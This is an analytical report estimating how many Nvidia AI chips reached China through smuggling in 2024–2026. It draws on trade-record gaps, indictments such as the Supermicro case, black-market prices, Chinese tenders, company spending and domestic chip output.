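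The same rule complicates the Malaysian finding. If China applies it consistently, most of the $3.8 billion should be servers that importers declared as made in Malaysia, such as those from the factories in Johor. Some may have gone first to Singapore or Hong Kong and been recorded by Malaysia as exports there. Ordinary servers sold legally to Chinese companies could create a gap in this way. The factories are large enough to account for it. The gap is about $130 million a month, or some 1,300 racks at $100,000 each, and Supermicro's new capacity alone was 5,000 racks a month.

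Servers made in Taiwan and sent on through Malaysia would then mostly be missing from the $3.8 billion. The two gaps would cover largely separate trades, and we can't tell from the Malaysian figure how much of the early 2025 surge ended up in China. Even if all the servers counted in the $3.8 billion had come from Taiwan, they would account for only about a third of the $11.3 billion of computers that Taiwan sent to Malaysia from January 2024 to April 2025.

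Chip supply chains often produce strange trade figures for harmless reasons. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that the United States has a surplus in chip trade with South Korea, one of the world's largest chip makers. Free zones and re-export rules make the figures even harder to interpret. Countries usually leave goods in simple transit out of their trade figures, and some also leave out goods that pass through a free zone without entering the domestic market. A server could therefore spend a week in a Malaysian warehouse without appearing in Malaysian statistics, even if nobody made a false declaration to the statisticians. This would explain the gap, but the shipment could still be illegal under American export rules.

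Exporters sometimes declare AI servers as other goods. In June 2026 Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers containing AI chips that an exporter had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The servers were worth S$16.7 million, or about S$232,000 each. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case reported in October in which the servers were declared as electric components. In both cases the servers were to go on to another Asian country. Had they got through, Malaysia would not have recorded them as server exports, but the importing country might have recorded them as server imports.

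Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. A trader who can't get a permit has a new reason to declare servers as something else, so the mirror gap could widen even if the amount of smuggling stayed the same.

Unit values would be the best way to choose between these explanations. If China's records showed imports from Malaysia at several hundred thousand dollars per server, that would be hard to explain with ordinary machines, provided that importers counted servers and not racks. The high values that Nanos and colleagues reported were mainly for 2026, so they support the case for smuggling in that year more than in 2024–25. A gap that widened suddenly would also be better evidence than one that had been large for years, because recording rules and free zones change slowly.

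Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade in public statistics at $11 billion or more for 2026. If all of it were AI servers that reached China, that would buy about 210,000 B200s in complete servers, or 530,000 H100e. They acknowledge that the customs code includes ordinary servers, and only some of the trade is direct imports into China. Their firm sells more detailed versions of the data. They also believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which a search confined to South-East Asia could miss.

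### Following the world's AI chips from Taiwan

Comparing two countries' trade records covers only one route. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, a public database that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced on October 27, 2026, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production data to estimate where all AI chips end up. By its estimate, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips made in China.

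Packaging is the step in which a factory joins a processor to its memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article about the explorer. Analysts can therefore start with Taiwan's exports instead of searching every country's trade for chips. They still have to work out what happens in countries that assemble servers for others, because a chip may enter as a component and leave inside a server rack.

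China's share is about 18% by number of chips, according to 何, who attributes the difference to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models. The two percentages imply that the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

A database of this kind is better suited to estimating long-term shares than to detecting sudden arrivals. If China held 2 million H100e out of 20 million worldwide, another 300,000 would raise its share from 10% to just over 11%. A small revision to the conversion factors could produce the same change.

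### Records of single shipments

A customs declaration can show what is in a shipment, which published totals cannot. Commercial firms sell declarations from some countries, including India and Vietnam. A declaration may give the exporter, the buyer, the date, the value and a description of the goods, sometimes with a model number.

In its September 2026 study, C4ADS used records of this kind to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s. The evidence for each shipment is much stronger than a mirror gap, because investigators can see in the records which chips were shipped and look up the companies involved.

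But $13.4 million would buy only about 520 H100s at $25,600 each, and it is only 0.4% of the difference between Chinese and Malaysian records. Shipment records are also likely to over-represent careless smugglers and countries whose customs declarations are sold by data vendors. A trader who writes "computer components" on the form won't appear in a search for Nvidia chips. And if a vendor added another country, the number of shipments found could double without any change in smuggling.

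A single importer's records can cover much larger sums when the trade is open. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents computing to Chinese customers, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than the whole Malaysian gap. Those records show who received the servers, but not whether the servers stayed where Megaspeed put them.

Analysts can still study a country's trade after it stops publishing its own figures, as they did with Russia. In April 2022, two months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its detailed customs statistics. Researchers turned to other countries' export records and found that European sales of sanctioned goods to nearby countries such as Kyrgyzstan and Armenia had risen sharply as direct sales to Russia fell. They also bought Russian customs declarations from commercial vendors to trace American-designed chips arriving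 from Hong Kong and mainland China. China still publishes its import figures. If it stopped, observers would have only the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded as a measure of servers shipped from Malaysia to China.

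## Court cases, investigative reporting and black-market prices

Prosecutors and journalists sometimes find out who moved the servers and whether anyone broke the law, which a gap between two countries' trade records doesn't reveal. They see smuggling at diversion, when chips leave the lawful supply chain outside China, and at resale, when a dealer inside China sells them to a customer.

Evidence of diversion comes mainly from indictments, while evidence of resale comes mainly from reporters who have talked to dealers, seen contracts or obtained photographs of the chips. Reporters can find dealers fairly easily because selling the chips is legal in China and dealers need customers. Epoch AI reasons that practically every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so a count of diverted chips and a count of resold chips should be about equal. Adding the two would count the same chips twice.

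### The Supermicro case

The largest case became public on March 19, 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in Taiwan named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that the three had a South-East Asian company buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the company sent servers on to China in unmarked boxes.

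The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers the company bought. Prosecutors put a value on the servers that reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million. They allege that most of the rest went there too, because the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, the defendants helped produce false leases to make the buyer's data centres look big enough, and set out dummy servers for inspectors to count.

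Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but it doesn't show how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

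Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100e. That is about $31,000 a chip, roughly the price of a chip alone, but the $2.5 billion was for whole servers. At $283,000 for a server with eight H100s and $414,000 for one with eight B200s, the same money would have bought about 57,000 chips, or 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figure for its biggest case may therefore be about 40% too high, even if every server went to China.

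At the same prices, the $510 million would have bought about 12,000 chips in roughly three weeks. At that pace, this scheme alone would have moved about 50,000 chips in a quarter, a sixth of an inflow of 300,000.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents Nvidia servers to Chinese customers, is a much less certain case. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 chips as possibly diverted. It assumes that 80% of them were B200s, so it counts them as about 111,000 H100 equivalents.

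Nobody has shown that those chips went to China. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that data centres often leave servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. Some of the 50,000 could have been in boxes, or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. But Huang said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect the boxes, and that Nvidia's top lawyer had then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

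According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation.

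The statement followed a New York Times report that Commerce had stopped its own inquiry (relayed in Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). The two departments said some public reporting was inaccurate but did not specify which reports. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of November 11.

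Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. He also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang that he had not reported to Nvidia's board, so his assurances about her company carry less weight than an independent audit would.

### Smaller cases and later ones

Epoch AI's list, published in April 2026, includes ten smaller cases, which together add about 30,000 H100e. In one case, a plea deal supports the conclusion that 1,776 H100s reached China, but others rest on interviews with dealers whom reporters identified only as "William" or "Mike".

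In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a Californian company. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each, almost exactly the estimated price of a server with eight H100s. If the other servers were similar, $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips.

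Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including an Nvidia manager. They say that 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China and that 56 more never left Taiwan (AP, *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, 2026). Fifty of the 74 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, so comparing Malaysian and Chinese customs records would not have detected any of them.

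| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant absent |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no reported charges |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | Mixed |
| EarthMade | 8,500 | 8,500 | Owner arrested and indicted |
| Taiwan | 590 | 1,500 | Nine people charged |

The first three rows are Epoch AI's figures. The last two assume eight chips per server and count a B300 as equal to a B200.

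The public learned about the Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 only ten months later, and about EarthMade's shipments roughly two years after the last one. If brokers brought in 300,000 chips this quarter, an indictment would probably come too late to serve as a warning.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. According to prosecutors, the Supermicro scheme was moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to China around that time. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Huang admitted, in a long closed interview with members of the House, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

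Two days after that interview, Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law and never knowingly diverted chips. He told senators that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". His admission is good evidence that smuggling occurs, because it runs against his company's interests, but he didn't say how many chips were smuggled. Analysts still have to estimate the total from known cases and the market inside China.

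### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI uses both. Its diversion estimate has four steps:

1. Add up the alleged cases, which come to about 282,000 H100e.
2. Reduce individual cases where it is unclear how many chips reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips.
3. Reduce the total again for false or exaggerated reports. The middle assumption is that 80% of what is reported is accurate.
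4. Divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that has come to light. The middle assumption is 25%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 80%.

Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e.

Epoch AI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each range. The median result is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

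The detection rate matters more than anything else in the model:

| Detection rate | Total with the reductions | Total if every allegation is true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 | 564,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 353,000 |

Counting every allegation as true raises the estimate by a factor of 1.8, while using the bottom of the detection range instead of the top raises it by a factor of eight.

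There is little direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI based its middle value partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% comes to light, and corporate fraud, where about 33% does. It chose a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler often uncover earlier shipments too. That seems reasonable, but a company that moves servers through shell companies may be easier or harder to catch than a tax evader. A note to the same report gives the upper end of the range as 60%, so the range is not entirely settled either.

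Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies errors in the known cases. In the rough calculation, Megaspeed contributes 44,000 H100e after the reductions, which becomes 178,000 when divided by the 25% detection rate. If Megaspeed's chips turned out to be in their boxes in Malaysia, the total would fall from 612,000 to about 434,000. Sun's guilty plea, however, makes the Supermicro allegations more believable, which is a reason for a higher total.

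Applying one rate to all smuggling is also difficult because Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the alleged H100e. If large schemes are much easier to spot than small ones, most of what remains hidden consists of small shipments, and multiplying the two big cases by four greatly overstates the hidden amount. But one more undetected scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro operation would add 141,000 H100e. The EarthMade case would add only 3% to the list, so it doesn't help much in choosing between these possibilities.

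### Counting dealers inside China

The resale estimate starts from the number of dealers. It follows the method that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, to estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. They relied on newspaper investigations from that summer. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors online and spoken to 25 of them. The New York Times had found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoken to 11.

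Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Both ranges are very wide, so the sensible midpoint is the one that differs from each end by the same factor. That gives about 75 dealers and 1,565 chips:

75 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips.

Some companies import chips directly instead of through a dealer. Epoch AI estimates that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, so if they handle 118,000 chips, the total is about 144,000 (118,000 ÷ 0.82). CNAS's own median estimate was about 140,000.

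Less was reported about the number of dealers in 2025, so Epoch AI widens its range to 20–200 dealers. It also allows for much larger dealers during the H20 ban from April to July, because the Financial Times reported that one firm, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of chips. Over the two years, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

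The reporters could see shops and advertisements more easily than completed sales. Several shops may advertise the same chips, and a dealer may sell to another dealer before the chips reach a user. Both would make the estimate too high. Reporters are also unlikely to hear about a large buyer that uses its own shell company, and missing that buyer would make the estimate too low.

Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, and the 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is close to 700,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of high values. For example, if each method gave three equally likely answers of 200,000, 500,000 and 1.6 million, each would have a median of 500,000. But averaging each answer from one method with each answer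 from the other would give nine results with a median of 900,000, because the high value raises an average more than the low value lowers it.

Averaging also narrows the interval. The top is nine times the bottom in the diversion estimate and ten times in the resale estimate, but five and a half times after averaging. Analysts can justify the narrower interval only if the two methods' errors are largely independent, and here the methods share some evidence. The Financial Times found that dealers had sold over $1 billion of chips during the H20 ban, which Epoch AI converts into 44,000 H100e. The $510 million of Supermicro servers moved in the same months would be about 29,000 H100e on Epoch AI's assumptions. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell how many chips are counted in both figures.

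### Three estimates from the same reports

CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024, and ChinaTalk added an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI covers both years. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | CNAS (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
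| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's count for 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 54% higher in H100e, because it assumes that about half the smuggled chips were B200s or the similar B300s. For 2024, ChinaTalk treats CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, arguing that smugglers prefer the best chips. Epoch AI interprets about one-third of the chips in the CNAS model as A100s, which are much weaker. This would lower ChinaTalk's total for the two years from 452,000 to 415,000 H100e.

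The medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's dealer counts and sales ranges. Both later estimates use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. If the newspapers overcounted dealers in the summer of 2024, all three estimates are too high. The best check would be evidence that doesn't rely on these reports, such as the gap in Malaysian and Chinese trade records.

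None of the three models would show a sudden inflow. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures, but it has no evidence of when most of the chips arrived. For 2024, it spreads the annual total across quarters according to how many H100s Nvidia's suppliers had made one quarter earlier. This puts 18% of the year's smuggling in the first quarter (a median of 29,000 H100e) and 33% in the last (52,000 H100e), with a steady rise in between. If half the year's chips had arrived in one month, the published figures would be the same.

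### Black-market prices

Dealers can change their prices long before prosecutors bring a case, so prices could give a much earlier sign of an inflow. At the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes both figures to one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters.

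Six million yuan is about $900,000, more than three times the estimated $283,000 that such a server costs through lawful channels. A year earlier, the price would have been about 2 million yuan, or $300,000, only slightly above the lawful price. This is surprising because Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Either H200s were unusually easy to get in late 2025, or "about three times" was a loose comparison.

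The two prices in October 2026 are more consistent. An H200 server provides 8 H100e, so it costs 750,000 yuan per H100e. If the Blackwell servers each hold eight B200s, they provide 20 H100e and cost 1 million yuan per H100e. Buyers would then pay about a third more for the same peak arithmetic in newer machines.

A rising price shows that chips have become scarcer relative to demand, but not whether fewer are arriving. Suppose Chinese buyers spend 30 billion yuan a quarter on smuggled H200 servers. At 2 million yuan each, they get 15,000 servers. If the price rises to 6 million, they get only 5,000. But if they also triple their spending because their AI products have become popular, they still get 15,000 at the higher price.

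The price could also rise because smuggling has become riskier, and brokers may want more money after the charges in the United States and Taiwan. Part of the rise may also come from servers becoming more expensive everywhere, so the difference between prices in China and Singapore is a better measure than the Chinese price alone.

A sudden fall in prices would be more informative, especially if demand for AI services was still growing. An inflow of 300,000 H200s in one quarter would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2025, so dealers could hardly keep charging three times the lawful price if many of those chips came onto the market. Prices could also fall before any chips arrived. When the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken, according to Epoch AI. In October 2026, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly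 in Hong Kong waiting for Chinese approval, but the mainland price was still high, which suggests that dealers didn't expect many of them to cross soon.

Comparing the prices of different servers would help identify why a price fell. If H200 servers became cheaper while Blackwell servers did not, an inflow of H200s would be a likely cause. If both became cheaper, buyers might have run short of money or switched to Chinese chips. Observers would need regular quotes from many dealers for the same type of server, because asking prices vary with the memory, networking and warranty included. Even then, they could miss chips that a company such as Alibaba imported for its own data centres, because those chips would never be on sale. Such imports would lower the price only if the company had previously been buying from dealers.

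## Chinese tenders, company filings and official totals

In China, public bodies publish procurement notices, large internet companies report their spending, and the government announces a national total for AI computing every quarter. The procurement notices are the most specific because they can name the chip.

### Procurement notices

Chinese ministries, state universities and military units buy much of their equipment through public tenders. The buyer publishes a tender notice with a specification and often a budget, and later an award notice with the winner's name, the price, and often the model and number of each item. A tender notice shows only what the buyer wanted. An award notice is better evidence because, according to Reuters, Chinese law requires the buyer to check that a supplier can deliver before announcing it as the winner.

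On October 21, 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an published an unusually clear award notice. Its management school chose Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology to supply two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The university does military research and has been on an American export blacklist since 2001. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* points out that the notice did not confirm delivery or identify the cards' source.

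The price was about $66,000 a card, more than two and a half times what an H200 costs through lawful channels. But it was 42% less than the 750,000 yuan per chip that dealers were asking for H200 servers that month. Some of the difference pays for the rest of the server, and chips in a server are usually connected by faster links than separate cards. An award records a price that a buyer accepted, so a series of awards would help check dealers' quotes.

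AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that the same university had also signed five contracts for rented computing in 2026. Two January contracts each gave its cybersecurity school seven months' use of servers with eight H200s for about 441,000 yuan. If each contract covered one server, the rent was 63,000 yuan a month. At that rate, an owner would need almost eight years to recover October's asking price of 6 million yuan, but less than three to recover the price of 2 million yuan a year earlier. The rent therefore supports the surprisingly low price implied for late 2025. But rental notices are weaker evidence of imports, because the server may be in another country.

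C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan, or $1.7 million, an average of about $30,000 each. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, awarded one of the contracts, for four A100s.

These tender notices are good evidence that restricted chips are in China, but they can't show how many. Epoch AI's median estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 implies about 150,000 over a period as long as the one C4ADS searched, so the 56 chips in the notices would be about one in 2,700. Private companies such as ByteDance buy far more chips than universities do, and they don't have to publish tenders.

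Public bodies' own purchases can also be hard to find. C4ADS noticed that restricted chips were often part of large orders with many other products. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government records for the data company WireScreen and found American chips inside servers described as "domestic". Official data sometimes conceal the buyer's name, according to The Wire China. The number of buyers identified also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. C4ADS (2024) reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers.

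A tender notice for an old chip may not reflect recent imports. Tom's Hardware reported that Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, but those chips could have entered China before the 2022 controls. Notices for newer chips are more informative. WireScreen found contracts for H100s that Tsinghua University awarded between November 2025 and May 2026. Those chips had probably been smuggled, because Nvidia never had general permission to sell the H100 in China. H200s that reached China before licensed ones began to arrive in 2026 had probably been smuggled too.

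Some tenders are far larger than anything in C4ADS's count. In July 2025 a company owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu, sought 48 servers with 384 H200s, for delivery by the end of the year. A June tender in Urumqi described a 20,000-petaflop computing hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, according to Gulf Times. If each of those servers held eight chips, the Huawei servers alone would provide about 27,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, more than the stated capacity of the whole hub. Because of this mismatch, neither the stated capacity nor the equipment list is a safe basis for counting chips.

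Tenders could still give an early sign of an inflow, because buyers publish them before the chips arrive. In *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation think tank in Washington, Cheung infers from procurement records that the controls were a meaningful constraint until January 2026. If that constraint disappeared, more buyers should ask for restricted chips by name, and award prices should fall. The number of separate buyers would be a better indicator than the number of chips, since a single order like Binhai's would multiply C4ADS's total by almost eight.

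### What the internet companies spend

Capital spending is money that a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as servers, buildings and land. Tencent and Alibaba are listed companies and report it every quarter. Tencent's spending has changed dramatically:

| Period | Tencent's capital spending, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Whole of 2025 | 79.2 |
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 |
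| April–June 2026 | 52.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 |

The 2025 figure was only 3% higher than the year before and below Tencent's own plan. Yang (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*, reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of GPUs and said the company had long wanted to buy chips but couldn't. This is useful evidence that no large inflow was reaching Tencent, although a company that has missed its plan also has a motive to blame suppliers.

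Tencent spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, but only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November. Half of that quarter's spending would have bought about 305,000 H200s at $20,000 each, so an observer watching for the arrival of 300,000 chips might have mistaken the spending for evidence that they had arrived.

Tencent's managers offered a different explanation. Zheng's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports them saying that the company was adding computing power through Chinese suppliers, and that less advanced computing was available to build or rent abroad. They expected the shortage to delay Tencent's next model. Lau also said equipment was expensive in 2026, so some of the increase in spending bought no additional chips. The spending total also includes land, offices and intellectual property, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500%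 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026).

Advance payments may give earlier warning because they come before delivery. Tencent's free cash flow in the quarter was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing. Zhidongxi's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) therefore puts those payments at 86 billion yuan, or about $13 billion. Tencent published these results on November 18, seven weeks after the quarter ended, and they don't show whether the suppliers are Chinese.

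ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private, so outsiders depend on leaks about its budget. A rough estimate of how many chips it could buy for use in China takes four steps:

1. Start with the year's spending. ByteDance raised its 2026 plan to over 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*.
2. Take the share for AI processors. EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, which relays a Financial Times report, puts this at 85 billion yuan of the original 160 billion, or 53%. Applied to the new budget, that is $15.9 billion.
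3. Subtract the share spent abroad. ByteDance plans a $25 billion project in Thailand. Over five years, that would take about a sixth of the annual budget. With other foreign sites, 25% is a reasonable guess, which leaves $12 billion for China.
4. Divide by the price of a chip. The same report put an H200 at about $20,000, so $12 billion would buy 600,000.

If the 85 billion yuan was for complete servers, and other parts added 38% to the price of the chips, the estimate falls to about 430,000 chips. The share of spending that goes to processors is also uncertain. The American Bazaar cites a South China Morning Post report that ByteDance would spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips alone in 2026 if it could buy H200s, and that the 2025 figure was 85 billion.

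The type of chip matters even more. The next table divides the same $12 billion among three alternatives. The 910C's price is assumed to equal the H200's.

| If all the money bought | Price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s | $20,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs | $20,000 | 600,000 | 460,000 |
| Chips like the H20 | $12,000 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |

EconoTimes reports that the major Chinese internet companies had each received around 10,000 H200s by November. At $20,000 each, ByteDance's chips would have cost $200 million, less than 2% of the $12 billion budget. The budget is therefore a rough ceiling on what ByteDance could import, and its legal H200 imports were far below it.

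Budget growth is also a poor sign of import growth. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, partly attributes the increase to the rising cost of memory and reports that a larger share would go to domestic chips. Alibaba may spend some of its budget on chips from T-Head, its own chip designer. In December, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives, so their spending could rise next year while their imports fall.

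### Chinese chip makers' accounts

Analysts have to subtract domestic output from any growth in China's computing power before attributing the rest to imports. A listed chip maker's accounts include its revenue, unsold stock and advance payments to suppliers. The advance payments can show that the company expects to make more chips. An IPO prospectus usually adds several years of sales by product and the share of revenue from the largest customers, and sometimes the number of chips sold.

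Sales figures are easiest to convert into a chip count for a company that sells little except AI chips, such as Cambricon. Hygon also makes general-purpose processors, and Moore Threads makes graphics cards for games, so analysts have to separate out those sales first. Kunlunxin belongs to the search company Baidu, whose group accounts leave out Kunlunxin's sales to other Baidu companies.

ChinaTalk has estimated cumulative sales for the main makers, partly from company reports:

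| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 |

Domestic output totals about 904,000 H100e, and Huawei accounts for 78% of it. Huawei isn't listed on a stock exchange, so it doesn't have to publish a prospectus or accounts like those Cambricon's investors receive. Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren together account for only 12%, so even perfect filings from all six would leave most of domestic output uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the total runs from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, mainly because analysts don't know how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e.

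The figures also go out of date quickly. Those for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame run only to about June 2025. An analyst who subtracts them from China's computing power in late 2026 will mistake more than a year of these companies' output for imports.

### The government's totals

Chinese officials publish a figure for "intelligent computing power", their term for computing suited to AI. They measure it in exaflops (EFLOPS), or quintillions of operations per second. In January 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, put the total for 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

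The number means little without the precision of the arithmetic, because chips are much faster with shorter numbers. The National Data Administration's annual report, described by Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, gives the same total as 1.59 million petaflops and specifies FP16, or 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, half its 8-bit speed, so:

1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 million H100s.

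If the total measured 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal only 800,000 H100s. If it measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it would equal about 24 million, more than the 20 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk cites for the whole world.

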